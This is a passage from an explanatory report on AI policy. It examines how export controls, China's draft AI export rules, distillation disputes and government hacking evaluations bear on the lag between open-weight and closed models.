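In November, critics accused Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick of failing to stop the diversion of Nvidia chips to China, according to CBS News' *Lutnick should have prevented the diversion of sensitive Nvidia AI chips* (2026). If they are right, the short lag arose under weak enforcement and is little evidence of what strict enforcement would achieve. But supporters of export controls cannot explain every short lag this way, because then no measurement could count against the policy.

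A more basic mismatch is that chip controls target countries, while AISI measures the gap between open and closed models. Developers in the US and Europe can buy any chip they can afford, yet the strongest open models mostly come from China. Willingness to publish weights evidently matters a great deal, and chip controls do not directly affect it. A control could slow Chinese companies and still leave the lag unchanged if an American company published a model as good as the ones they would have released.

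Records of how much computing power each open model's developer used would be better evidence of the effect of export controls, as would comparisons of the same developers before and after a rule change. AISI's published estimates include neither. They also miss a possible benefit of the controls that doesn't affect the best model's test scores. A company short of chips may still train one excellent model but be unable to serve it to many customers or run many experiments.

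### China's draft export controls

China could change the lag more directly than the US can. On 16 October 2026 its government proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to its list of prohibited and restricted exports. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the state newspaper Global Times, reports that the draft would prohibit exporting the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence or critical infrastructure. Companies could still export restricted technologies with a licence. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry called the revision routine and said it was not directed at any country.

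China's draft AI export rules would exempt technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The rules would cover deploying a restricted model on overseas servers, but not access through an app, website or API.

A new model is not yet public when its developer decides to publish it, so the exemption may not cover a first release. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to the newsletter ChinaTalk (*MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*, 2026). On 22 October, an account affiliated with China's state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them overseas, according to *China won't stop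 its AI from going global* (2026). Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights the following month, so the draft has not so far stopped the release of leading open models.

The Chinese government could still use registration to delay or refuse a release. If it started withholding the strongest models, the lag would grow within months, even if Chinese laboratories were catching up with American ones.

### Distillation and access to closed models

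In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This can save much of the work of finding good solutions, so access to a closed model may help a trailing developer catch up.

On 22 July 2026, Kratsios accused Moonshot of covertly copying Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most advanced public model, to build Kimi K3 (Digital Journal, *White House accuses China's Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI*, 2026). He alleged large-scale distillation (Chow, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, 2026). Researchers replied that the claim lacked evidence, and some pointed to K3's own technical innovations (Shen, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, 2026).

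The release dates don't fit the claim that K3 was mostly a copy of Fable 5. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, and Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July, just over five weeks later. Moonshot must have begun training such a large model well before June, so it could have used Fable 5's outputs only in the last part of training. That part can matter a lot, as K3.1 Pro's later improvement shows, and Moonshot could also have used earlier closed models.

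The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's weakness at writing exploits. This is plausible because Fable 5's filters pass suspicious requests to a weaker model, so a developer who copied Fable 5's answers would collect little about advanced hacking and a lot about everything else. But K3 would have the same weakness if Moonshot had devoted less of its own training to hacking, so the test results aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

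Closed developers could make distillation harder by checking customers' identities, limiting how much each account can use and hiding the model's intermediate reasoning. Whether this would lengthen the lag depends on how much open-weight developers rely on closed models, and nobody has published an estimate of the effect in months. Open models took about seven months to match Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted to selected partners, compared with lags of four or five months for GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro on the short tasks. The restriction may have contributed to the longer lag, but Mythos Preview was also an unusually large advance, which would take longer to match in any case, and the figures come from different tests.

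Limits on access to a closed model would probably be most useful just after its release, when no other model can supply equally good answers. They become less useful as rivals release comparable models, including open ones that anyone may copy from. They also hinder defence, because they leave most defenders without the best tools for part of the lag.

### How politicians and analysts read the results

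In July 2026, Clark and Lutnick used the same few measurements to support opposite messages. Clark presented AISI's estimate as evidence that the gap was shrinking. Three days after Clark's newsletter, AISI and CAISI published their assessment of Kimi K3. Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, used that assessment as proof of American leadership.

The data support both readings, because a lag in months and a difference in ability are separate measurements. Clark was describing open models' lag in months, which had fallen since 2025. In the K3 assessment, UK AISI and CAISI compared a new Chinese model with the best American models available on the same date and found a wide difference in hacking ability.

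Lutnick's conclusion goes further than the assessment. The preliminary results cover one Chinese model and two kinds of hacking task. They do not show who leads in other fields, how long the lead will last or which policy produced it. In November, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, used the claim of leadership to criticise Lutnick, writing that the US could not keep its lead in AI if his department failed to enforce its own controls (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Tells Lutnick*, 2026).

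The December result can also be cited selectively. The AI Security Institute reported that the gap had broadly held and that openly available models had become better at hacking. A government that wants to show it is still ahead can cite the stable gap. The improvement in open models matters more to a hospital or a small firm, because attackers will use those models whether or not better ones exist elsewhere.
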